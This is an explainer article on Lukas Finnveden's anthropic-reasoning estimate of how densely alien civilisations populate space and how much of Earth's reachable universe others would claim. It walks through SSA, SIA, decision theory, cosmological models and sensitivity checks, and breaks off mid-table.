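# Lukas Finnveden on anthropic reasoning, the density of alien civilisations, and how much of space would be claimed without us

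## What did Finnveden ask, and which theories does the answer rest on?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the number of stars, which is so large that intelligent life should have arisen many times, and the fact that nobody has found any trace of it beyond Earth. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1950 asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. Most writing on the paradox tries to explain this lack of evidence. Lukas Finnveden instead used it to estimate how much of space others would settle if life from Earth never did. In "Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox", a 2019 post on the EA Forum and LessWrong (discussion sites popular with people who worry about the long-term future), he asked how many of the galaxies that we or our successors would have settled first would eventually be taken by someone else.

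Finnveden concluded that the answer was roughly two thirds of them. By the same calculation, Earth-originating life would arrive first at only about 5% of the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that probes leaving Earth now could reach before cosmic expansion carries them away. Other civilisations would already hold the rest. Finnveden calls these intergalactic civilisations because they send probes to other galaxies and settle them.

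No astronomer has detected an alien civilisation. Finnveden estimates how common they are from two facts, that we exist and that no aliens have reached us. The second is fairly ordinary evidence. How to interpret the first is an unsettled question in anthropics, the study of what observers should believe or do given that they exist, and his estimate depends heavily on the answer.

### Where the post came from

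Finnveden did most of the work during a research internship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the effective altruism movement. He credits many of the ideas to an earlier essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering. The immediate prompt was *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that argued there was no paradox left to explain.

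"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" criticises how people use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. People usually plug in one best guess per factor. A toy version with nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, illustrates the problem. If every factor is set to the midpoint, 0.1, the chance of a civilisation per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor instead varies across its whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because sometimes several factors are low together and their product is very small.

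The real factors are much less certain than that. For the rate at which life starts on a habitable planet, Sandberg and colleagues used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before taking any search for aliens into account, they got a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The lack of evidence for aliens raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on which evidence is considered. A failed search of nearby stars for radio signals barely changes the figures, while the absence of settlers changes them a lot. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Sandberg called the result "a statement about knowledge and priors, not a measurement".

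The paper also gave the apparent lifelessness of the universe a neutral name, the Fermi observation. Finnveden uses the term more narrowly, for the fact that no alien civilisation has reached our galaxy, as far as we can tell. (He sets aside the possibility that they are here and hiding.) He departs from the paper by also treating our existence as evidence. Sandberg and colleagues start with the possibilities that chemistry and biology leave open, then update on the apparent lack of life elsewhere, but draw no special conclusion from the existence of humans.

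### Is our existence evidence of anything?

Anyone who asks how easily life arises will find that it arose on their own planet, however rare life is. Life's appearance on Earth may therefore not be good evidence that life arises easily, even though it was more likely to happen if life turns up on most planets. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give an extreme example in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Whether most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

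Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Which class to use is an unresolved problem for the view. In a very large but finite universe, a civilisation just like ours will appear somewhere even if the chance on each planet is tiny. Every hypothesis about that chance therefore predicts at least one copy of us, so the existence of one doesn't favour any of them, and someone using SSA keeps their prior probabilities. With priors as broad as those of Sandberg and colleagues, this leaves a good chance that we are alone.

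Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of a hypothesis should rise in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it predicts. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes it as reasoning as if you were picked at random from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist, and not just from those who do. To apply SIA, you multiply each possible world's ordinary probability by the number of observers in that world who could not tell their situation from yours, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. If you began at even odds between easy and hard intelligence, you would end up thinking the easy version 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

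Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a simpler case that involves no biology. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the rooms. An SSA user still thinks the odds are 50–50, since everyone finds themselves in a room either way. An SIA user thinks tails is 100 times as likely, because there are 100 times as many people you could be. Then you learn that your room number is ten or lower. The SIA user returns to even odds, because ten people would learn this whichever way the coin landed, while the SSA user now favours heads by 100 to 1.

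The two camps disagree about what we can infer from the mere fact that we exist, and their answers can differ by arbitrarily many orders of magnitude. Finnveden avoids this disagreement by setting aside the question of what to believe.

### Deciding for all the copies at once

Finnveden thinks the correct approach is Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT). Under ADT, we leave the probabilities unchanged and count the effects of a choice across everyone whose choice is linked to ours. Exact copies are the simplest example, because they have the same information and think in the same way, so they all make the same decision.

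Armstrong illustrates it with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they offer to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. The problem is to decide how much she should pay for it.

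Call the price £x, and leave the chance of tails at one half. On heads she buys once and loses x. On tails she buys twice, without knowing it, and gains 1 − x each time. If she cares about the total, her expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below 67p. That is also the most that an SIA user would pay, since they think tails has a probability of two thirds. But Beauty has not changed her mind about the coin. She pays more because on tails her decision happens twice. If she cared about the average gain per waking, the tails term would be ½ × (1 − x), and she would stop at 50p, just like someone who follows SSA.

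The same thing works for any number of worlds. Let P be the prior probability of a world, N the number of our copies in it, and V the good that an action does there each time one of us takes it. For an ADT agent who adds up the good, the action is worth the sum of P × N × V over all the worlds. An SIA user first turns P × N into a probability, by dividing by the total of P × N, and then multiplies by V. That division shrinks the value of every action by the same factor, so it can't change which action comes out best. (The SIA user must then count only the effects of their own act. Someone who adopted SIA and *also* took credit for all the linked copies would be counting them twice.)

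Finnveden's moral assumption is what he calls total consequentialism, the view that what matters is the total good in the outcome, so twice as much of the same good is twice as valuable. Under ADT, an average utilitarian would behave much more like an SSA user, and Finnveden doesn't claim to know what follows for someone who thinks value has an upper limit. For infinite universes, he carries over the advice that holds for every large finite size and hopes that philosophers will find a justification later.

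SIA and ADT are also only roughly equivalent, as Armstrong pointed out in a comment under the post. One theory might say that only planets almost exactly like Earth have life, but that they always have it, while another says that every planet has a 50% chance of having life. SIA favours the first by two to one, because the first theory predicts twice as many observers in exactly our position. An ADT agent also cares about beings who reason as we do on rather different planets, and the second theory predicts far more of those. Finnveden's model only counts Earth-like planets, so the difference has little effect on his calculations.

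Someone who accepts SIA can read the headline figures as forecasts and should expect others to have taken about 95% of the reachable universe before we get there. Finnveden prefers ADT, so he treats the figures as weights for decisions. He can think it quite likely that we are alone and still plan as if the universe were crowded, because in the crowded case far more copies of him are making the same plan. A later EA Forum post, *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations*, usefully recasts such calculations as wagers over possible worlds.

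On the question of what we should expect telescopes to find, Armstrong argues in *Anthropics and Fermi* that intelligent life in the universe has no well-defined probability. We can score everyone's guesses for accuracy, but we then have to choose whether to average the scores over all observers, which rewards SSA-style guesses, or add them up, which rewards SIA-style ones.

### Tomasik's earlier version

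Tomasik had reached a very similar view four years earlier. His Reducing Suffering essay, *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, originally graded each explanation partly by its fit with SSA or SIA. In February 2015 he added a section that dropped those grades in favour of ADT. He had finally absorbed a friend's advice: "You should think of yourself as all of your copies at once."

On this view, the weight of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the amount of space that planets with copies of you would colonise. Your copies colonise almost nothing if life is extremely rare, and much more if it is common, until civilisations fill most of space and an extra planet just takes room from its neighbours. Tomasik thought rare life was much more likely a priori, so he concluded that we should act as if Earth is "pretty rare but not extremely rare", with similar planets not very far outside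 the region we can expect to colonise.

Tomasik also asked whether aliens would eventually take our part of the universe if we didn't. He compared two hypotheses, that spacefaring civilisations arise there once every 10 billion years and that they arise once every 10 trillion. Life has had only about 10 billion years so far, so there would be about a thousand times as many copies of us at this date under the first hypothesis, which therefore deserves a thousand times the weight. Taken literally, this makes it almost certain that somebody would replace us. Tomasik distrusted his inputs too much to go above about 70%, and he noted that in an expanding universe latecomers can't spread as far as we could. He had no model of how far they would spread or how many would come, so Finnveden set out to supply one.

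### Three guesses about the number of civilisations

Before presenting the full model, Finnveden gives an example simple enough to work out by hand. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. He considers three possibilities, that civilisations appear once per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars, and treats them as equally plausible to start with. He also assumes that travel between galaxies is possible.

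| One civilisation per | Expected number in the observable universe | Copies of us, relative to the last row | Is an empty sky believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ stars | 10¹² | 10²⁰ | Hardly at all |
| 10²⁰ stars | 100 | 10¹⁰ | Yes |
| 10³⁰ stars | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | Yes, we expect it |

In the bottom two rows, a region of 10³⁰ stars (a hundred million observable universes) contains one civilisation on the rarest guess and ten billion on the middle guess. Very few civilisations would be copies of ours, but the proportion is the same on both guesses, so it cancels out. An SIA user therefore thinks the middle guess is about 10¹⁰ times as likely as the rarest one. An ADT agent leaves the odds nearly unchanged but gives the middle guess 10¹⁰ times the weight, because each decision is carried out that many times as often. For someone who follows SSA and doesn't add up copies, the two guesses remain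 roughly equal in weight.

The extra copies give the top row another factor of 10¹⁰ over the middle one, but the empty sky counts against it. The Sun formed fairly late compared with most stars, so most of those 10¹² civilisations would have had a head start on us. Some would have stayed at home and some would have been too far away. But if we should have expected λ of them to reach the Milky Way by now, the chance that none did is roughly e^(−λ). At λ = 23 that chance is one in 10¹⁰, which cancels the whole advantage from the extra copies. With 10¹² civilisations, it would be enough for one in 40 billion to have had both the wish and the time to come here.

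The middle guess avoids this problem. If a hundred civilisations were scattered through the observable universe, it wouldn't be surprising if all of them had begun too late or too far away to have reached us.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, later expressed the same trade-off as a product. The number of civilisations at our stage, at our date and under an empty sky is proportional to the rate at which civilisations appear, multiplied by the share of space that expanding ones have not yet filled. As civilisations become more common, the first factor rises proportionally, while the second stays roughly constant over a wide range and then falls sharply. Most of the weight therefore lies just below the density where that fall begins, near the highest density at which a galaxy like ours still has a decent chance of being unclaimed today. At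 that density, about a hundred civilisations exist or will exist. None has reached us yet, but in a few billion years their frontiers will meet ours, in galaxies that they would usually have reached without us.

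## How does he get from an empty sky to 5% of reachable space?

Three rough guesses are enough to show where most of the weight falls, but to work out how much space anybody gets, Finnveden also needed to know when civilisations appear and how far they can travel. His full model has one main unknown, f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce an intergalactic civilisation. He estimates f from the empty sky and our existence, then simulates how civilisations that common would divide the galaxies.

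### What goes into f

Finnveden adapts the Drake equation and writes f as a product of three fractions:

f = fl × fi × fs

Here fl is the fraction of Earth-like planets on which life starts, fi is the fraction of planets with life that produce an intelligent species with a civilisation, and fs is the fraction of civilisations that eventually send probes to other galaxies. The Drake equation also has a term for how long civilisations last. Finnveden drops it because he assumes that a civilisation spread over several galaxies won't die out everywhere at once.

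For fl and fi he borrows distributions from Sandberg and colleagues, who model the start of life as a chemical accident. The expected number of times life starts on a given planet, r, is a rate per unit of suitable material, multiplied by the amount of material and the time available. They think the time is uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude, since life might need a brief geological window or might have billions of years. The amount of material is uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude or more, and r as a whole by at least 200. They therefore give r a log-normal distribution (a bell curve over the exponent) with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The chance that life starts at least once is fl = 1 − e^(−r), which is nearly equal to r when r is small and nearly 1 when r is large.

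Nobody knows where to centre the bell curve. Sandberg and colleagues were arguing that we may well be alone, so they made their case harder by choosing a median of one start per planet. Finnveden was arguing that we should act as if life is fairly common, so he made his case harder by choosing a much lower median, one start per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. Even with that median, the curve is so wide that r has about a 2% chance of being above 1, in which case most planets get life.

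The other two fractions have much narrower ranges. Finnveden takes fi to lie between one in a thousand and 1, and fs between one in ten thousand and 1, with equal probability for each order of magnitude. He excludes lower values of fs because if practically no civilisation ever spreads into space, ours won't either, and nothing we decide today will affect who gets the distant galaxies.

The resulting prior for f runs from nearly 1 to below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Only about 1% of the probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵, the range that turns out to matter.

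### When civilisations appear

A civilisation that arose five billion years ago could have been here long before us, while one that arose yesterday could not, so the model needs a history of planet formation. Finnveden starts from the history of star formation. He uses a curve from Madau and Dickinson (2014), in *Cosmic Star Formation History*:

ψ(z) = 0.015 × (1 + z)^2.7 / (1 + ((1 + z)/2.9)^5.6)

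The redshift z measures how much the universe has stretched light since it set out, so a larger z means an earlier time. On this curve, star formation peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, at roughly nine times today's rate, and has been falling since. Finnveden extends the decline into the future. (The curve gives the mass of new stars in solar masses, which his post labels as a number of stars. The slip is harmless, because a constant factor in the number of planets cancels out later.)

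Planets like Earth need elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals and which stars had to make first. Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, estimated how long this delayed their formation. In his model, stars with less than about a tenth of the Sun's metal content have no Earth-like planets. Above that level, the chance of having one rises with metal content, then falls at the high end because metal-rich stars tend to have giant planets that migrate inwards and destroy any young Earth-like planets. When Finnveden applies this model, planet formation peaks about 2 billion years after star formation.

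Not everyone finds such a long delay. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, assumed that metals make no difference to the number of Earth-like planets, and found that even requiring a minimum metal content would remove fewer than 10% of them. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, found that the formation of Earth-like planets broadly follows star formation, with a wide peak around redshift 1.5, a little over 4 billion years after the Big Bang. Finnveden's choice therefore looks late, which makes the future somewhat more crowded in his model. But the two earlier studies both found that most Earth-like planets are older than Earth, about three quarters of them according to Lineweaver and 80% according to Behroozi and Peeples.

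Earth took about 4.55 billion years to produce a civilisation, and Finnveden takes that as typical. He models the time a planet needs as a bell curve centred on 4.55 billion years, with a standard deviation of 1 billion, and cuts it off below 2 billion and above 8 billion. Our own history is the only data point behind the curve, and he calls his choice of shape "quite arbitrary". He then combines the curve with the planet-formation history to get c(t), the number of planets per unit of volume per year on which a civilisation could appear at time t.

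### How far they travel

Finnveden assumes the probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, a figure he takes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They imagined a 30-gram self-copying machine that lands in another galaxy and builds whatever it needs from local material. Launchers at home can accelerate it, but it must carry the fuel to slow down. If it brakes from 80% of light speed with a fusion rocket, the whole probe must weigh about 14 tonnes at launch. Braking from 99% with the same rocket would raise the launch weight to more than a billion tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send two of the fusion probes to every galaxy within their range.

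Cosmic expansion complicates the journey. A probe that coasts gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, so one that starts at 80% of light speed is down to 56% after 10 billion years. Coasting probes launched today could get to galaxies that are now up to 7.6 billion light-years away. Finnveden instead lets his probes stop and reaccelerate every 300 million years, which keeps them close to 80% throughout and extends their range to roughly 10 billion light-years. To a good approximation, the distance covered is

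d = 0.8c × ∫ dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light, a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t compared with today, and d is measured on a map of where galaxies are now. When the universe was smaller, a given length of flight crossed more of that map. An early start is therefore worth a great deal. On Finnveden's figures, a civilisation that set out 5 billion years ago could reach 2.7 times as much space as we can, and one that sets out 10 billion years from now will be able to reach only 15% as much.

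### How many planets could have sent someone here?

Suppose a civilisation launches probes at time t. They could have reached the Milky Way by now if they started within a sphere around us whose radius is the distance they could have travelled since t. Call the volume of that sphere V(t). It is enormous for early launches and shrinks to zero as t approaches the present. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for coasting probes, those launched a billion years ago could have reached us from about a million galaxies, and those launched 4 billion years ago from about 106 million.

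Multiplying V(t) by c(t) and adding up over the whole history of the universe gives N, the number of planets from which colonisers could already have reached us, if those planets had produced any:

N = ∫ c(t) V(t) dt ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁶

For comparison, Lapi and colleagues estimate that there are about 10¹⁸ habitable Earths in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. N is smaller partly because it includes only planets that formed early enough to have produced a civilisation and are close enough for slower-than-light probes to have reached us.

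Each of the N planets has a probability f of producing an intergalactic civilisation, so we would expect fN of them to have sent somebody here. As with the three rough guesses, the chance that none did is about e^(−fN). If f is 10⁻¹⁵, the expected number of arrivals is about 17, and the chance of an empty sky is one in 36 million. If f is 10⁻¹⁷, the expected number is 0.17, and the chance of an empty sky is 84%.

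By itself, the Fermi observation that the sky looks empty only rules out large values of f. It barely distinguishes between values below about 10⁻²⁰, because the sky would almost certainly be empty under any of them. Someone who started with Finnveden's prior and updated only on the empty sky would be about 99% sure that f is below 10⁻²⁰, and would expect never to meet another civilisation.

The anthropic weight, which is the number of copies of us that each possibility contains, has the opposite effect. Finnveden takes this number to be proportional to fl × fi. He leaves out fs because it concerns what civilisations do after they reach our stage, which doesn't affect how many reach it. The proportionality needs defending because fl and fi describe life and intelligence in general, not just creatures like us. Finnveden argues that before we look at our own history, we have no reason to think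 our route to civilisation is unusual, so if routes to civilisation are twice as likely on average, ours is too. Most of the extra weight then goes to worlds where life often arises in roughly the way it did here. RNA-based life on Earth is a reason to expect more of it elsewhere, but it is little evidence about silicon-based life.

The table shows the combined effect of both updates if each order of magnitude of f starts out equally likely. The last column is scaled so that the highest possible weight is 1.

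| f | Arrivals we should have expected by now | Chance of an empty sky | Weight after both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 17 | 1 in 36 million | 0.000001 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 | 18% | 0.83 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.17 | 84% | 0.40 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.017 | 98% | 0.05 |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0017 | 99.8% | 0.005 |

### Why the answer is so specific

Finnveden starts with a prior spread over 200 orders of magnitude and ends with a distribution concentrated in about two, which may seem suspicious. He got this distribution by drawing many random numbers, but a short calculation gives nearly the same answer and makes it easier to see why the range narrows so much.

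Across the range that matters, his prior is almost flat in the logarithm of f. A value between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶ is about as likely as one between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻¹⁷, although the first interval is ten times as wide. The probability density for f itself must therefore be proportional to 1/f. The anthropic weight, fl × fi, is equal to f/fs, and averaging over the possible values of fs just leaves f times a constant. The empty sky contributes e^(−fN). Multiplying the three together gives

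(1/f) × f × e^(−fN) = e^(−fN)

The prior and the anthropic weight cancel, leaving an exponential distribution. Its mean is 1/N, or 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, and its median is ln 2/N, or about 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finnveden's simulated median is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. We should expect this small difference because his prior isn't perfectly flat, falling by about 3% for every tenfold increase in f.

A mean of 1/N means that fN is 1 on average. Reasoning from our existence raises the estimate of the density of civilisations until we should have expected about one visitor by now, and the empty sky stops it from going much higher. The resulting distribution is much narrower than the prior, though 90 per cent of its weight still spans a factor of nearly 60, from 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

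This also explains why the absolute number of planets doesn't matter. If Earth-like planets were ten times as common at every point in history, N would be ten times as large, the estimate of f would be ten times as small, and space would hold as many civilisations as before.

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, separately arrived at the same exponential curve after Toby Ord asked how SIA would change some earlier estimates. Olson uses the rate at which expanding civilisations appear in a given volume rather than a fraction of planets, but the cancellation is identical. Extending the prior by any number of orders of magnitude does not visibly change the result. Olson writes that an answer that depends so little on cosmology or on anyone's prior "might actually be cause for skepticism", because SIA is then supplying nearly all the information, and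 Olson considers SIA the weakest part of the argument. Finnveden's estimate has the same weakness for anyone who reads it as a forecast.

### Letting the civilisations spread

The value of f measures how often civilisations set out. To find how much space each of them gets, Finnveden simulated a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light-years. That is much further than we could travel, but civilisations that started earlier can travel further, and their probes might meet ours in between. The sphere contains about 400 billion galaxies, too many to follow one by one, so he scattered about 100,000 points through it at random, each standing for some 4 million galaxies.

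The simulation starts at the Big Bang and moves forward in small steps. At each step, every point that is still empty may produce an intergalactic civilisation, with a probability that depends on f and on how many planets are the right age. If it produces one, probes spread out from it at 80% of the speed of light, and the program records when they would reach every other point within range. Each point goes to the civilisation that reaches it first. Finnveden has the program delete any civilisation that would have reached Earth before today, because we know that none did.

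He ends his calculation 60 billion years after the Big Bang, when planets form at less than a thousandth of today's rate. This cutoff may exclude most planets. Behroozi and Peeples think the universe may eventually make over ten times as many as it has now, and they expect most of the new ones to form between 100 billion and a trillion years from now. But by then, expansion will have cut every group of galaxies off from the rest, and with f as low as 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻¹⁶, a single group is very unlikely to produce a civilisation of its own.

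Finally, he compares the recorded times with the times at which probes leaving Earth now would arrive. At each point, another civilisation arrives before us, would arrive after us, or never arrives. He ran the main version 500 times for each value of f.

At the median value, f = 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, Earth-originating life gets first to only 0.5% of the space it could reach. Without us, other civilisations would eventually have taken almost all of that 0.5%.

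Finnveden averages our share over the whole distribution of f, which gives about 5%, ten times our share at the median. The average is so much higher because our share rises quickly as civilisations become rarer. Above the median, our share is at most 0.5%, so that half of the distribution adds no more than a quarter of a percentage point to the average. Nearly all of the 5% therefore comes from the half in which civilisations are sparser, especially from cases where we happen to have a lot of room.

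Those same cases lower the displacement fraction, which Finnveden calls q. This is the share of the space Earth-originating life would reach first that other civilisations would eventually take in its absence. At the median f, q is close to 100%. In the sparser cases, more of the space we reach first would have stayed empty without us, and these cases count for more in the average because we get so much more space in them. The average q is 64%, and the other 36% would have stayed empty permanently. The summary at the top of Finnveden's post loosely rounds these figures to around 70% and 30%.

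The 5% is a share of all the space we could reach, and the 64% is a share of that 5%. Imagine 1,000 galaxies that probes from Earth could reach. On Finnveden's averages (using his more exact figure of 4.7% for our share), other civilisations would already hold about 953 of them when we arrived, and we would be first to the other 47. If we never set out, others would eventually take about 30 of those 47 (64%), and 17 would stay empty.

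## Does the estimate survive other assumptions and other models?

Finnveden's displacement fraction of 64% depends on a hypothetical probe, a star-formation curve extended 46 billion years into the future, and the one planet known to have produced a civilisation. He reran the simulation with other assumptions, and q stayed between about 50% and 80%.

| What changes | q |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the main version) | 64% |
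| Probes start at 80% of light speed and never reaccelerate | 51% |
| Probes travel at 50% of light speed, and we could see civilisations from afar | 56% |
| Civilisations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to appear | 60% |
| Civilisations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to appear | 73% |
| Planets form as early as stars do, and civilisations appear quickly | 49% |
| Planets form 2 billion years later than in the main version, and civilisations appear slowly | 81% |

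### Why speed cancels and timing doesn't

If probes travel at a tenth of the assumed speed, they could have reached us from only a thousandth of the volume. An empty sky is then weaker evidence against other civilisations, and the estimate of f rises a thousandfold. We can also reach only a thousandth as much space, but it has a thousand times as many civilisations per unit of volume, so we face as many competitors as before. The overall number of planets cancels out in much the same way.

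The cancellation is exact only if probes maintain their speed. Coasting probes slow down, and they lose more speed on longer journeys. Journeys that could have reached us by now are fairly short, while those that would fill today's empty galaxies may last tens of billions of years. Coasting therefore removes more future arrivals than past ones, and q falls to 51%. Finnveden considers this case less plausible, because a slow probe could get much further by stopping to reaccelerate, and a very fast probe would hardly slow down.

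Timing is different because the empty sky is evidence only about civilisations that have had time to get here. Together with the anthropic weight, that evidence sets the expected number of past arrivals at about one. The number still to come depends on the ratio of civilisations that start later to those that started earlier. Assuming that more of the habitable planets form late raises that ratio. The empty sky is compatible with a crowded future if most habitable planets are young, but if most are old, it has stayed empty despite billions of years of opportunities, and civilisations must be rare.

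Anthropic reasoning also favours some of these histories over others. Finnveden gives the late history about 7.5 times the weight of the main version, and the main version about 6 times the weight of the early one, because civilisations that start at the same time as ours get more space in total if planets form late. If the three histories were equally likely before this weighting, the weighted average of q would be about 78%. They probably shouldn't be treated as equally likely, since Behroozi and Peeples, and separately Lapi and colleagues, found that planet formation follows star formation quite closely. Good astronomical evidence could outweigh even the factor of about 45 between the late and early histories.

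Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom about the same anthropic problem, commented on the EA Forum that he trusted Finnveden's estimate to within a few orders of magnitude but was less sure of the specific figures. He added that much or most of our expected impact could still come from cases where we hardly overlap with aliens. Finnveden's averages partly support this, since 36% of the space we reach first would otherwise have stayed empty. Shulman also thought that as many parameters as possible should be free to vary, because our late arrival is evidence about when life arises as well as how often.

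Finnveden replied that he had little confidence in his exact distribution for f, but was much more willing to believe that q lies between 30% and 95%. His main doubts were whether intergalactic travel is possible and whether the universe became habitable more suddenly than he had assumed. For example, gamma-ray bursts might have sterilised most galaxies until recently, then become rarer as star formation declined. Civilisations would then appear at about the same time and share space more evenly. Finnveden guesses that such a history could have 10 to 100 times more anthropic weight, but he thinks a sudden change is unlikely because burst frequency varies so much between types of galaxy.

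### How hard is it for intelligence to evolve?

Biologists disagree about when intelligence tends to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter's "hard steps" model assumes that intelligence depends on several evolutionary changes, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet remains habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows roughly as tⁿ, so most planets that succeed do so late in their habitable period. Earth, with perhaps a billion habitable years left, seems to fit this pattern.

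Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable, first for certain intermediate forms of life and then for us. Watson defended the older model later that year in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox, that intelligence arises on only a few lucky planets. That argument can't add much to Finnveden's calculation, which already counts the fact that we see no aliens as evidence.

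Neither side's view would change Finnveden's result much. When he moved the median of his prior for the start of life by a hundred orders of magnitude, the median estimate of f rose only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. The dispute matters more for timing. With many hard steps, q rises and civilisations tend to arrive late, especially if some planets stay habitable much longer than Earth. The environmental account is closer to Finnveden's bell curve around 4.55 billion years.

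The estimate would change more if life starts easily and probably leads to intelligence. Then f could be as low as 10⁻¹⁶ only if almost no civilisation ever expands. Finnveden's prior excludes this, because he assumes that at least one civilisation in ten thousand expands.

### Is the obstacle still ahead of us?

A commenter on LessWrong asked why the post ignored an argument that Katja Grace made in 2010 about the Great Filter, which is whatever stops lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. The filter might be behind us, if life or intelligence rarely arises, or ahead of us, if civilisations at our stage rarely expand. Grace argued that SIA makes a filter ahead of us more likely.

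For example, f could be 10⁻¹⁶ in two different worlds. In the first, one planet in 10¹⁶ reaches our stage and every civilisation that reaches it expands. In the second, one planet in 10¹² reaches our stage, but only one civilisation in 10,000 expands. The sky looks equally empty in both. But the second world, with its late filter, contains 10,000 times as many civilisations in our position, so an SIA user thinks it is 10,000 times as likely as the first and expects us never to expand.

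Finnveden accepts this as a consequence of SIA, but replies that it makes little difference to a total consequentialist, since each civilisation in the late-filter world has only a ten-thousandth of the chance to affect distant galaxies that it would have in the other world. The extra copies and the smaller influence cancel, so the two worlds keep the relative weight they had at the start. Because f is the same in both worlds, any civilisation that does expand faces the same competition in either. He leaves out worlds where nobody can expand, since the question of who would replace us doesn't arise there.

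This is a good reason to ignore such worlds when making decisions, but not when making forecasts. If nobody can travel between galaxies, the fact that we see no aliens doesn't limit how many planets reach our stage. With Finnveden's priors for life and intelligence, an SIA user who started with a one-in-a-million credence that such travel is impossible would end up nearly certain that it is. The prediction that others will hold 95% of reachable space therefore applies only if travel between galaxies is possible.

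*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* gives SIA users a way to avoid the doomsday conclusion. A civilisation that spreads through space could run enormous numbers of simulations of civilisations at our stage. Worlds where expansion is common might then contain the most observers like us, and SIA would favour those worlds instead. This reasoning would also imply that we are probably in a simulation.

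### What do other models find?

Olson's calculation under SIA also gives an estimate of how full the universe will become. In his model, the number of civilisations whose probes could ever reach a typical place, if none blocked another, is about 164 times the number whose probes could have reached it by now. Averaged over the SIA distribution, only about 0.6% of space stays empty forever. Finnveden's figures imply that 1.7% of the space we can reach would stay empty without us. His figure should be somewhat higher, because he excludes every civilisation that would already have reached Earth, which leaves more empty space near us.

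Astronomers could also test a prediction of Olson's version. If civilisations expand at a fraction v of light speed and visibly alter their galaxies, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − v³, or 49% at Finnveden's speed. Finding none in a search of the whole sky would be evidence that civilisations are somewhat rarer, but it would raise the share of space that stays empty to only about 1.2%.

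Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reduces the problem to three numbers: how often galaxies launch self-spreading probes, how fast the probes travel, and when the launches begin. If launches began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by today if there were more than about one launch per million galaxies. Near light speed, one launch per billion galaxies would be enough. The SIA estimate is also centred on a half-full universe, since at the median value of f, a given galaxy has exactly a 50% chance of still being unclaimed today.

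Tristan Cook built the most detailed model of the group in 2022, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly and visibly change the space they control. The model has eight uncertain parameters. Four describe how hard it is for a planet to produce a civilisation, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps. Two describe how long planets can support life and how hostile the early universe was. The last two are the fraction of civilisations that expand and how fast they expand. Cook therefore lets the timing of life vary, as Shulman had wanted.

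Cook used three sets of priors. The balanced set is roughly based on the priors of Sandberg and colleagues, with about a 50% chance that civilisations arise less than once per volume the size of the observable universe. Cook then updated on when we arrived, how long our planet has been and will remain habitable, and the absence of visible grabby civilisations. The table shows how much weight each approach then gives to our being alone in the observable universe.

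| Approach | Optimistic prior about life | Balanced prior | Pessimistic prior about life |
|---|---|---|---|
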